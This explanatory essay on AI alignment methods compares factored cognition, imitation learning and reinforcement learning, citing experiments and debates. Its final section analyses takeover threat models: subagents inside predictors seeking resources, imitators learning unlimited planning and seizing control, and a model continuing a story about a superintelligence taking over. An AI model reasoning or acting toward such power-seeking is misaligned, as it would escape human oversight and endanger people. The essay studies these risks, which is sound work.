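The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to people in their twenties. Clues to their real age were scattered through the review, which might run to 5,000 characters, and no quotation of about 200 characters could correct the impression. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer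 was glad it had spread, but not that the reviewer was glad because of its politics. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed this gap, and the critic of the argument couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review described the missing step.

Under the ordinary rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked missing evidence. Ought proposed letting critics write explanations and splitting the steps further. More steps would make each judgment easier but give judges more chances to reject a sound argument. If judges pass a valid step 95% of the time, they accept a sound four-step argument 81% of the time and a sound hundred-step argument only 0.6% of the time. Larger trees therefore need much more reliable judges or a more forgiving way of combining their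 verdicts.

### Summarising books in pieces

In 2021, OpenAI used a fixed way of splitting up a bigger task, summarising whole books. A version of its GPT-3 language model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries together, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level, so the model learned by both imitation and RL. They could judge each summary without reading the whole book.

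To test the result, OpenAI had people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Summaries from the best model scored a 6 about 5% of the time, a 5 about 15% of the time, and lower the rest of the time. Summaries written by people averaged about 6. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of unconnected events.

Dividing the book may be partly to blame. Someone summarising chapter two doesn't know that a lost glove will convict the murderer in chapter thirty, and so leaves it out. Today's models can read most novels whole, so they no longer need to divide them to summarise them. The experiment did show that people can train a model on a task too long for them to check, at least when the designers can see in advance how to divide it, as they could here by following the page order.

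### Wentworth's case against factoring

Wentworth thought the outcome of such experiments was predictable from working life. In a 2022 post that he labelled a one-sided rant, he compared HCH, Christiano's ideal tree of people, to an infinite bureaucracy, and asked why anyone would expect it to do better than real bureaucracies. He said that large organisations are bad at thinking even though most officials are decent people who are trying to help.

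He thinks this is because good interfaces are scarce. An interface here is a way of dividing a problem so that people working on one part don't need to know much about the other. Production lines and markets for interchangeable goods have good interfaces, which often took decades to develop. New ones are hard to invent, and anyone who could do it reliably would get rich. People in a tree that solves unfamiliar problems have to invent them constantly.

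Wentworth also gave the example of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law, where neither knows both. He expects an owner who is also a legal expert to get a much better contract than the pair. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a designer who could write code did far better than a designer working with a programmer. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, and he thinks they still have no good general solution.

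A commenter who had worked on laser equipment agreed, saying that ten engineers could design a better device than one, but only because they explained things to each other all day and ended up knowing much of the same things. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with the laser was to change the software, or to notice that the customer needed something different. He thought replacing the ten with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

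Shah and Dai replied that, unlike office workers, the copies in a tree would share a goal, so there would be no office politics. Developers could also work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each employee. Shah added that the tree's size might allow entirely different strategies, since a hundred rounds of amplification with two sub-questions each would approximate a tree with $2^{100}$ members. He felt fairly good about a coalition of copies of himself that had time to practise.

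Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but said that if the scheme depended on it, researchers should already be testing it with people. He didn't accept the point about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Dai pointed out that in the usual economic models, most of the waste in organisations comes from people having different interests. Without those differences, it would be puzzling that large firms exist. Wentworth answered that people who agree on everything still have to find out what each other's time and effort are worth, and that this is hard. Another commenter agreed, and gave the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely, yet spent hours each week negotiating what was safe. The negotiations mostly stopped once they put a price on risk, of a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching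 the virus. Dai thought this problem might matter less in a tree with unlimited free labour, though he remained sceptical of HCH overall.

Wentworth raised another worry that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Somebody deep in the tree might ignore her question and reply with a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Each person above her would then decide whether to pass it on. An enormous tree would produce many such messages, and the one that reached the top would be the one people felt most compelled to repeat, whether or not it was true.

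The examples of pairs seem weaker than the rest of his case. The lawyer and the owner each lack knowledge that took the other years to acquire, but copies of one person all have the same background. A copy instead lacks the context of the larger question that hers came from. Ought's judges lacked context too, and this hurt their performance a lot even when the whole text was one film review. The engineers' experience also concerns lost context, and none of the replies explains how a copy would know which details matter to the others.

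### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Checking every step may not be enough, even when the helpers are honest and careful. In 2020, after studying debates between people on physics questions, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what they called obfuscated arguments, which reach a false conclusion through a great many steps, each of which looks fine. An expert can be confident that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which step is faulty.

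For example, suppose an adviser claims that 3,233 is prime. It's enough to show that no whole number from 2 to 56 divides it, so he splits this into two claims, one for 2 to 29 and one for 30 to 56. A judge who checks the second range finds that 53 divides 3,233 and rejects the argument.

Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes of a hundred digits each, and the adviser divides the range into a billion intervals. Exactly one of his billion claims is false. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, so an honest critic knows that the argument fails. But she can't say which claim is false, and each interval is too large to search. A judge who looks at any one claim should think it almost certainly true. If she follows Ought's rule of rejecting an argument for its weakest step, she will accept this one, because no step looks weak.

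In this case the critic can instead win by showing the judge the quick test, whose steps are easy to check. A transport planner who has seen forty forecasts go wrong may have no comparable test. She distrusts the forty-first because of that experience, which she may not be able to break into steps. A tree of helpers that trusts whichever argument survives step-by-step checking will accept the forecast.

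In 2025, Irving and colleagues proposed a debate as a remedy. The critic only has to estimate how probable each step is, without finding the bad one. Their proof requires that small errors in these estimates don't change the conclusion. The billion intervals don't meet this condition, because an error of one in a billion on each claim is enough to hide a factor.

### Language models that call themselves

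Language models now divide problems among copies of themselves, which makes some of these questions much easier to study. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes a simple version with two commands. The model uses the first to pause, write a sub-question and start afresh with only that sub-question in view. It uses the second to return an answer, which the system adds to the paused text while discarding the reasoning that led to it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) calls the text that the model can currently see the "active frame".

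Yang and colleagues prove that any computable problem can be divided in this way. If a computation takes $T$ steps, each frame needs room only for the original input plus an amount of text proportional to $\log T$. One of their proofs breaks a computer's operation into questions about its earlier states. To find out what a memory cell holds after step 1,000,000, the model generates questions about what a few cells held after step 999,999, and so on back to the start. Each question is short because a step number up to a million fits in 20 binary digits.

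This goes beyond PSPACE, since the chain of paused questions can be as long as the computation itself. It also shows that a guarantee of small pieces is of little use by itself. The model can ask about a program's memory only if someone already has a program that solves the problem, and nobody has one for transit policy. Yang and colleagues also tested the design on logic puzzles and on Go with a four-by-four board, where it allowed longer reasoning than the alternatives did. The models learned how to divide these problems from worked examples of systematic search, which for Go came from an exact solver. So, as in the 2018 amplification experiment, the training data already contained the right way to split the problem.

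In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let existing models choose how to divide a task. They put the user's text in a programming environment instead of in the model's input. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, and the code can call a model on any part, thousands of times if necessary. In the main tests, GPT-5 wrote the code and delegated to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that could write code but couldn't call a model, so their results separate any improvement due to calling models from any due to writing code.

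| Task | GPT-5 alone | With code, no calls | One level of calls | Three levels of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from 1,000 documents | 0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Answer questions about a large program | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Sort a long list of questions by type and count them | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Find pairs in such a list that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

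In the first two rows, nearly all of the improvement comes from keeping the text outside the model. The thousand documents contain at least 6 million tokens and GPT-5 could read 272,000, so it scored zero only because they didn't fit. Code can search the documents for a name, and calling more models adds little.

The last two rows are more relevant to factored cognition. Both lists fit well within GPT-5's limit, and delegating still helped. Classifying the question on each line requires reading it. Without calls, the model had to rely on keywords, but with calls it could have GPT-5-mini read line by line. Giving the small pieces to a weaker model therefore produced better results than the stronger model got alone. But these pieces are the easiest kind, because each line can be classified without the others. The test with pairs also had only 20 questions.

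Deeper trees didn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder, an open model, its score on questions about programs fell from 66 without calls to 44 with three levels. The model often made syntax errors in its code, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them.

These four tasks mostly test a way of handling long inputs. Another experiment comes closer to testing the original hypothesis because its problems require long reasoning. It uses LongCoT-mini, a set of problems built from sub-problems that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with the programming environment and one level of calls. The overall gain came from large improvements in chess and logic, while scores fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science.

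Zhang and colleagues then gave the model hints on how to divide the problems. Its scores rose to 32.0% in mathematics and 46.0% in computer science, both higher than without hints. The model could evidently solve the parts once it was told how to divide the problems. This fits Wentworth's view that good divisions are the scarce part, even though these problems were designed with divisions built in.

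## What can reinforcement learning do that imitation cannot?

Imitated people arranged in a tree of helpers can do more than any one of them could alone. An imitator can also outperform its teachers without a tree. Its operators can run many fast copies of it, as Cohen proposed, though this doesn't improve any single decision. An imitator can sometimes also make better decisions than its teachers by averaging out their individual mistakes.

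### A majority vote of chess players

Suppose a chess position has seven plausible moves. Each player in the training data finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other six at random, so each of those gets 10%. A perfect imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. But whoever runs the model can choose a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, which changes each probability $p(a)$ to

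$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's move probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the model plays the best move 73% of the time, and at 0.25 it does so about 98% of the time. Near zero it always plays the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote of the players.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on real chess games. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, without giving them a board or a list of the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone they had copied. The third did not play better than the players it had copied.

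In the 1000 model's games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways. Zhang and colleagues also found that players' moves varied least in the 1500 data, which may be why lowering the temperature helped that model least.

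A vote can't remove a mistake that most people share. If 40% of players fall into the same trap and only 35% find the right move, the model falls into the trap every time. Zhang and colleagues also prove that an exact imitator can't beat its best teacher if each teacher supplies an equal share of the data, because its expected score is the average of theirs. The model improves by departing from exact imitation when it runs. In the hotel booking example, a near-zero temperature would make the agent always send the refund, raising the average rating from 0.56 to 0.60 and removing the false confirmations. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their method removes errors, and say it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could devise.

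### Games in which researchers tried both

RL improved on imitation in the original AlphaGo, which DeepMind described in 2016. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict experts' moves from about 30 million Go positions. It then used RL to improve a copy of this network, which played against earlier versions of itself and was rewarded only for winning. Without any search, the RL network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games.

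The imitator did, however, work better than the RL network when DeepMind used each to suggest moves to AlphaGo's tree search. The developers thought this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single best move.

AlphaGo Zero, whose training loop resembles amplification, used no human games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day of training and went on to play far better.

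RL needed more help from people in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) first learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth of the rankings. The imitator ranked above 84% of players, within the range of the people it had copied. After RL, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8%. DeepMind reported that the human data was critical, since RL did much worse without it.

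RL depends even more on imitation in Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft them into better tools. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI built an agent that plays with a mouse and keyboard, taking 20 actions a second. Many people post videos of themselves playing, but the videos don't record which keys they press. So the researchers paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while a program logged their actions. They used these logs to train a model that infers the keys from the video, applied it to 70,000 hours of web video, and trained an imitator on the result.

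| Training | Most advanced result | Time a proficient person needs |
|---|---|---|
| RL from scratch | Hardly ever collects a log | A few seconds at a tree |
| Imitating web videos | Crafting table | 50 seconds, 970 actions |
| Further imitation of chosen early-game play | Stone tools | 2.3 minutes, 2,790 actions |
| Imitation followed by RL | Diamond tools | Over 20 minutes, 24,000 actions |

RL from scratch fails because it can only reinforce successes that the agent reaches by chance. Cutting one log takes about 60 attack actions in a row, even when the agent is already facing the tree. If a random agent attacks half the time, it manages 60 in a row about once in a billion billion tries. The imitator cuts down trees from the start, so RL has successes to reinforce.

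On its own, the imitator made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44. RL helped the agent make diamond tools, which it had failed to learn by copying, but skilled people make them too. Go is stronger evidence that RL can go beyond people. All three games suit RL unusually well, because a program can keep score and a failed attempt uses only computing time.

### Reasoning without demonstrations

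Mathematics problems with known answers have the same advantages. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained R1-Zero by applying RL to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on examples. The model attempted each question 16 times. A program rewarded attempts that had the correct final answer and the required format, regardless of how the model had reasoned.

Training compares each attempt with the others on the same question. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

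$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the reward counts only correctness and four of the 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to write text like the right attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

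R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average score of human competitors. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches. Guo and colleagues think that training on human solutions can hold a model back because people often leave these steps out of their written answers.

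Even so, much of R1-Zero's ability came from imitation. The pretrained model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematical reasoning and some answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also fine-tuned the same pretrained model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, partly based on R1-Zero's output. This version scored 59.0% before any RL of its own, and RL raised its score to 74.0%. Once one model discovers a method of reasoning by RL, other models can therefore learn it by imitation with much less computation.

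The gains also depended on having a reliable reward. RL made little difference to DeepSeek's results in software engineering, because testing the code was too slow to allow much training. For tasks like writing, where no program can check the result, Guo and colleagues used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of RL.

### Following a rule that changes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on tasks whose rules changed after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions such as "north", then had to use directions such as "left". The instructions always stated the current rule. Each task had a text version and a picture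 version.

| Task under the new rule | Starting score | After RL | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation scores are for single steps. In every case, RL helped a little and fine-tuning did harm. The model that had practised copying "north" seems to have kept giving compass directions regardless of the instructions. RL still needed some fine-tuning first, because otherwise the model didn't keep to a format the checking program could read.

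These demonstrations all followed a single rule, so the study is weak evidence about imitation of varied human behaviour. Choosing better examples may also narrow the gap with RL, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to do this. RL of the kind DeepSeek used already filters its data in effect, because the model learns nothing from questions it always or never gets right.

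### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A higher score after RL can mean two things. The model may be solving problems that it could never solve before, or it may be finding more reliably the solutions that it used to find now and then. Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

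$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For example, suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the rest. Suppose that after RL it has a 50% chance per attempt on 60 of the 100 problems and no chance on the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 30% |
| 10 | 15% | 60% |
| 100 | 69% | 60% |
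| 256 | 80% | 60% |

RL has made this model far more useful to someone who wants an answer on the first attempt, but has reduced the range of problems it can solve even with repeated attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL versions solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine points higher without RL when it had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

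Some of these successes could have been lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one 23% of the time. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the original model solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt used correct reasoning. The sample is small, but they found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very hard.

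They also tested a model that had learned by imitating R1's reasoning. It solved more problems than the original model, no matter how many attempts each was given. So in this comparison, imitation widened the range of problems a model could solve and RL didn't. R1 was much larger than the model imitating it and had itself been trained with RL, so the comparison can't show where R1's extra ability came from.

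Other researchers soon disputed the general conclusion. Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that pass@k overrates the original models because it counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, they found that RL widened the range of problems the models could solve. Researchers at Nvidia ran RL on a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied problems. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the original never solved at any number of attempts they tested.

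Later work suggests that whether RL adds abilities depends on the choice of training problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen in pretraining. RL improved pass@128 when the problems were just beyond what the model could already do, but not when they were too easy or too hard. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can add abilities if developers choose a suitable sequence of training problems.

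This makes sense given how the training works, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in a batch of 16. Practising on easier problems first can raise that chance enough for the model to start learning from the hard one. Yue and colleagues acknowledged that more RL, better exploration or practice over several rounds of interaction might produce abilities that their models lacked.

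The distinction between new and more reliable abilities also matters less for long tasks. If a task has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time before RL and 90% after, its chance of completing the task rises from one in $10^{20}$ to 12%. The original model could in principle do the task, but nobody would ever see it succeed. Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise the successful one.

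RL's contribution to the most capable models is harder to measure, because companies seldom publish scores for the same model before and after RL. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models' ratings in competitive programming had risen from 808 with GPT-4o to 1,673 with o1 and 2,724 with o3, and attributed much of the gain to RL. But those models may differ in other ways. The same year, xAI said it had used about as much computing power for RL on Grok 4 as for pretraining. DeepSeek's V4 specialists each went through both fine-tuning and RL. This is good evidence that developers find RL worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much less capable a 2026 model would be without it.

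### Can an imitator keep learning?

Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that imitation has a deeper limit, which is that it can't teach a system to keep learning in the open-ended way that people do through experience and RL programs do through training. AlphaZero, for example, starts with random moves and develops strategies that nobody showed it. Byrnes says that a person who spends 20 years in a career acquires new ways of thinking, and that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those years.

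Byrnes had put the problem to Wyeth in an earlier exchange, using AlphaZero as an analogy. Suppose developers train AlphaZero at chess until it reaches an Elo rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and stop there. They then train a transformer on the whole history of AlphaZero's improvement, freeze the transformer's parameters, and have it continue the history. AlphaZero could reach 3,500 with millions more games against itself, but Byrnes is confident that the frozen transformer could not.

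Byrnes grants that an ideal predictor could imitate AlphaZero's learning, because it considers every possible program and would eventually find AlphaZero's learning procedure and run it. A real transformer is limited to what a network of its type can compute. AlphaZero improves by repeatedly changing its parameters, and each change builds on the earlier ones. A transformer with fixed parameters would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only temporary calculations. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out, and a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

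To show what would be missing, he imagines sealing a large group of brilliant people in a virtual world for 100 years. Anyone who opened it afterwards would find whole new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doesn't believe that frozen language models could do the same, however much text they could keep in context. He thinks they might combine existing ideas in useful ways, but couldn't keep developing new ideas that build on one another.

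Several readers objected that a language model can write notes to itself. If it works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation, it can use that explanation in its later reasoning. Byrnes replied that the notes are just more text, which the model has to interpret again each time it produces a token. A network has a limited number of layers for this, and he doubts that one pass could take it from knowing nothing about matrices to understanding eigenvectors, which depend on them. A person's notes help her because her brain has changed since she began studying.

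One objector still thought RL might train a model to write notes it can absorb quickly. He added that automating AI research might not require many new concepts, because the field already has well-developed ones. If he is right, Byrnes's limit could be real without preventing very powerful systems.

Byrnes's argument also applies to most language models trained with RL, since developers normally freeze their parameters before release. He contrasts systems that keep changing their parameters with systems that have stopped. RL has an advantage in the sealed box because it can produce its own feedback, such as a won game or a program that passes its tests, whereas an imitator has nobody new to imitate.

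Iterated amplification is an awkward case for Byrnes because it doesn't depend on a frozen imitator. It changes the model's parameters in every round and supplies new demonstrations from the team. Byrnes accepts that a repeated process of this general kind counts as continual learning, but he doubts that language models in a closed loop could use it to develop useful new concepts. In Christiano's scheme, a person remains in the loop and could supply new concepts, although she would have to develop them in small pieces of work.

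### Wyeth's reply

Wyeth agrees that today's methods can't do what he needs, but he argues that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person would learn too. He wants better algorithms that imitate people faithfully over much longer periods, with no separate goal for the learning. He points out that language models already learn a little from the text they are given, and that they acquired this ability by predicting text. A method that extended this ability might let an emulation learn for months instead of minutes.

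Byrnes had instead described such a system as an imitator with another learning method attached. He warned that this method could change the system's goals, and the safety argument for imitation would then no longer apply. Wyeth replied that he was proposing imitation throughout.

Byrnes then asked why an imitator should be able to continue scientific progress if it couldn't continue AlphaZero's. Wyeth had called it certainly false that an imitator could continue AlphaZero's progress, but once he understood that Byrnes was including future imitators, he said that they could. They would need access to the chess simulator and would have to play about as many games as AlphaZero. This makes his position consistent, but it also means imitating a learner may take about as many resources as learning directly.

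Neither Wyeth nor Byrnes has shown that his view is right. Wyeth hasn't described an algorithm that does what he wants. Byrnes relies on an intuition about what transformers can practically compute, and several readers pointed out that such a limit would apply to transformers, not to imitation itself. Byrnes accepts that a network with a large enough memory could in principle copy another system's learning, but he doesn't expect anyone to be able to train one, or to run it at a reasonable cost.

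### What would settle it

Since 2022, researchers have trained transformers on records of RL agents learning to do tasks, and some report that the transformers pick up the ability to learn. Byrnes thinks they have mostly picked up the strategies the agents found. He compares this to someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss and then beats it in two. That person has learned how to beat that boss, but not how to work out how to beat the next one.

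A better test would stop the teacher's training well before it reaches its best play, as in the AlphaZero example. If the frozen imitator then found strategies better than any in its data, and kept improving about as the teacher would have, that would be strong evidence for Wyeth. If it levelled off near the best play it had seen, even with a simulator and plenty of games, that would favor Byrnes's view. One reader reported a small success of the first kind. He trained a network on 50-round records of a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and the network learned to imitate the method and kept learning up to round 100. But that method only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, far less than a chess program has to learn.

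Byrnes's test for new concepts is to train a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then give it textbooks on the subject to read while its parameters stay frozen. He predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Researchers could also train a second copy on the same textbooks. If the frozen copy did as well as the trained one, notes and long reasoning would substitute for changing parameters.

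The most direct evidence on Wyeth's plan would come from experiments with people. Researchers could record someone studying an unfamiliar subject for six months, train an imitator on the first three months of recordings, and see whether it then learns at that person's pace. The subject would have to be missing from the rest of the imitator's training data, because otherwise the imitator could seem to learn things it already knew.

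Success at long programming tasks wouldn't show which view is right, since Byrnes thinks a model that has read billions of lines of code can do them by recombining what it knows. A proof of an open mathematical conjecture might not either, because people could argue about whether it contained a new concept. In the linear algebra test, they would know in advance which concepts the model had never seen.

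## Would an accurate imitation of a human be safe?

Imitation may never produce systems as capable as RL does, so the case for it depends mostly on safety. Cohen and Hutter argued in AI Magazine in November 2025 that a system that took control of humanity and let it die out would be a poor imitation of a human, because nobody has ever taken control of humanity and very few people would let it die out.

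Most of the paper answers six arguments that an imitator would probably cause extinction anyway. Cohen and Hutter took these from sources including blog posts, a short story and a tweet, and rewrote each one as numbered steps. In most of the arguments, some part of the imitator has a goal of its own and takes over the system's behaviour. It matters whether Cohen and Hutter's answers are right, because they want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents more heavily than imitators.

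### A planner inside the predictor

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, would need goals, although people had told him it wouldn't. He says it would need them to decide how to think, because finding a good answer involves choosing what to learn and how to approach the problem.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a program imitating a person may need a part that decides where to direct its attention in order to predict that person well. This part, which they call a subagent, has the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so the subagent would take control of humanity and use everything it could get for computing.

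They reject the last step. Suppose the subagent is deciding which of a customer's earlier messages to examine before predicting an employee's reply. It needs a model of what its choices do. In a simple model, a choice changes the rest of the calculation, and nothing after the prediction matters. In a more complicated model, the choice also affects the outside world through the hardware, for instance by changing how much heat a chip gives off. Because engineers build computers so that such effects don't normally matter, the subagent has never observed one. Both models fit its experience, but the complicated one needs extra rules for how a choice inside the program changes a physical machine. A subagent that learned the simple model would have no reason to attack anyone.

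Yudkowsky pointed out that even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects slightly. Cohen and Hutter can accept this, because they deny only that the subagent would learn about such effects. Their answer works best for an imitator that learns from a fixed record. An imitator that acts while it learns also changes what it will have to predict next, and a subagent that cared about many future predictions could do better by making people more predictable. But standard imitation training scores each prediction separately, so it does not reward this.

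In 2023 Yudkowsky made a shorter argument about imitators: a system that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal contains the ability to do such reasoning. Cohen and Hutter agree but don't think this makes the system dangerous. A planning routine takes a goal and a list of possible actions and returns a plan. If the imitator uses this routine to work out how a manager would get a factory built, the plan is just numbers in memory that help predict her next email. The routine could do harm by itself only if its task were to choose those numbers for their effect on the real world, which isn't part of imitating a manager. People also plan fairly lazily, so imitating a manager well doesn't require a plan to take over the world.

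One reply is that developers do connect imitators to real email accounts, where the manager's plan would be carried out. But the plan would be the sort a manager makes, so the risk would depend on what kind of person she is.

The writer Gwern Branwen described another route to disaster in a 2022 short story. A model trained on human text comes to treat its recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI. It continues the story as it predicts such stories go, and takes over the world. Branwen didn't think this was likely, but thought it plausible enough to discuss. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has little reason to interpret its output this way unless somebody deliberately starts such a story. Even then, it would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows how to take over the real world. This is a good answer about extinction, but it doesn't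 rule out the model continuing a story about a character who commits fraud, which plenty of authors know how to do.

### Is unlimited planning simpler than human planning?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger worried that an imitator would learn to plan but get the details wrong. Training a flexible model to imitate people's decisions should produce an approximation of the process behind them, which includes planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the model might plan toward different aims from those of the people it imitates, and it could seek power as a means to its own aims.

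His example is a person who plans only for a limited period. Write $u_t$ for how well things go at time $t$. She chooses the plan that maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t,$$

where $T$ is as far ahead as she looks. The imitator might learn the same rule without the limit, and so maximise the sum over all future time. A manager who plans to the end of the year fills her orders and goes home. A planner with no end date has a reason to secure its supplies for centuries, and to deal with anyone who might interfere.

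Cohen and Hutter restate the worry by arguing that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so optimal planning will probably be an imitator's simplest explanation of some human actions. In similar situations, the imitator would then plan optimally, which typically means taking control of humanity first.

First, they answer that no human action on record is optimal in this sense. Someone may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but she doesn't seize the world's resources to make sure the paper is good. Second, they grant that people might happen to act optimally in a few kinds of situation, but argue that the imitator needs a rule that fits all its data, and a rule under which people act like people except in those situations is more complicated than one under which they always do.

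Cohen had given Krueger the first answer in 2019, in terms of an ideal predictor that compares hypotheses. To use invented numbers, suppose unlimited planning takes 20 fewer bits to describe than human planning, so the predictor starts out treating it as about a million times more likely. The manager then goes home at six, which had a probability of 1/2 under human planning and 1/1,000 under unlimited planning. This shifts the odds toward human planning by a factor of 500. After three such observations, human planning is about 120 times more likely than unlimited planning.

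This works only when the two hypotheses make different predictions. A record of ordinary life contains so many people stopping work that the hypothesis of unlimited planning should soon be ruled out. Subtler mistakes could remain if they affect behaviour only in situations that no demonstrator faced, such as controlling a whole country's resources.

Krueger called Cohen's reply a very good argument, though he hadn't decided how conclusive it was. He was thinking of a neural network, which doesn't learn by eliminating hypotheses from a list. He suggested that a network often learns through a series of "aha" moments, and memorises the cases that don't yet fit. It might first discover planning in general and only later refine it into the limited planning that humans do, with its shortcuts and restrictions. In between, there would be a dangerous period when the network plans, but not yet as a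 human does.

Cohen and Hutter argue that if a better explanation of the data is only a small change away, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change. Their claim is about the result of training, whereas Krueger was worried about what happens during it. But ordinary imitation training only compares the model's predictions with what the person did and adjusts the parameters. Nobody carries out the predictions, so a crude planner that exists for a thousand adjustments has no way to send an email. The crude planner is more dangerous if the imitator acts while it learns, as in DAgger, or if developers release the imitator before the refinement is finished. It would also be dangerous if it could somehow prevent its own refinement.

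Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. He noted that small errors in imitation may be harmless, and that developers could choose a kind of model that can't plan in this way. He also claimed only that imitation might produce a dangerous planner. Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to think this is unlikely in a system that has finished learning, but they don't show that it's impossible.

### The demon in the prior

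Christiano's 2016 argument is the strangest of the six. It concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what it has seen. If $U$ is a computer and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, the predictor starts by giving a sequence of observations $x$ the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

This is called the universal prior or Solomonoff prior. A program that is ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times the weight, and its running time does not affect its weight.

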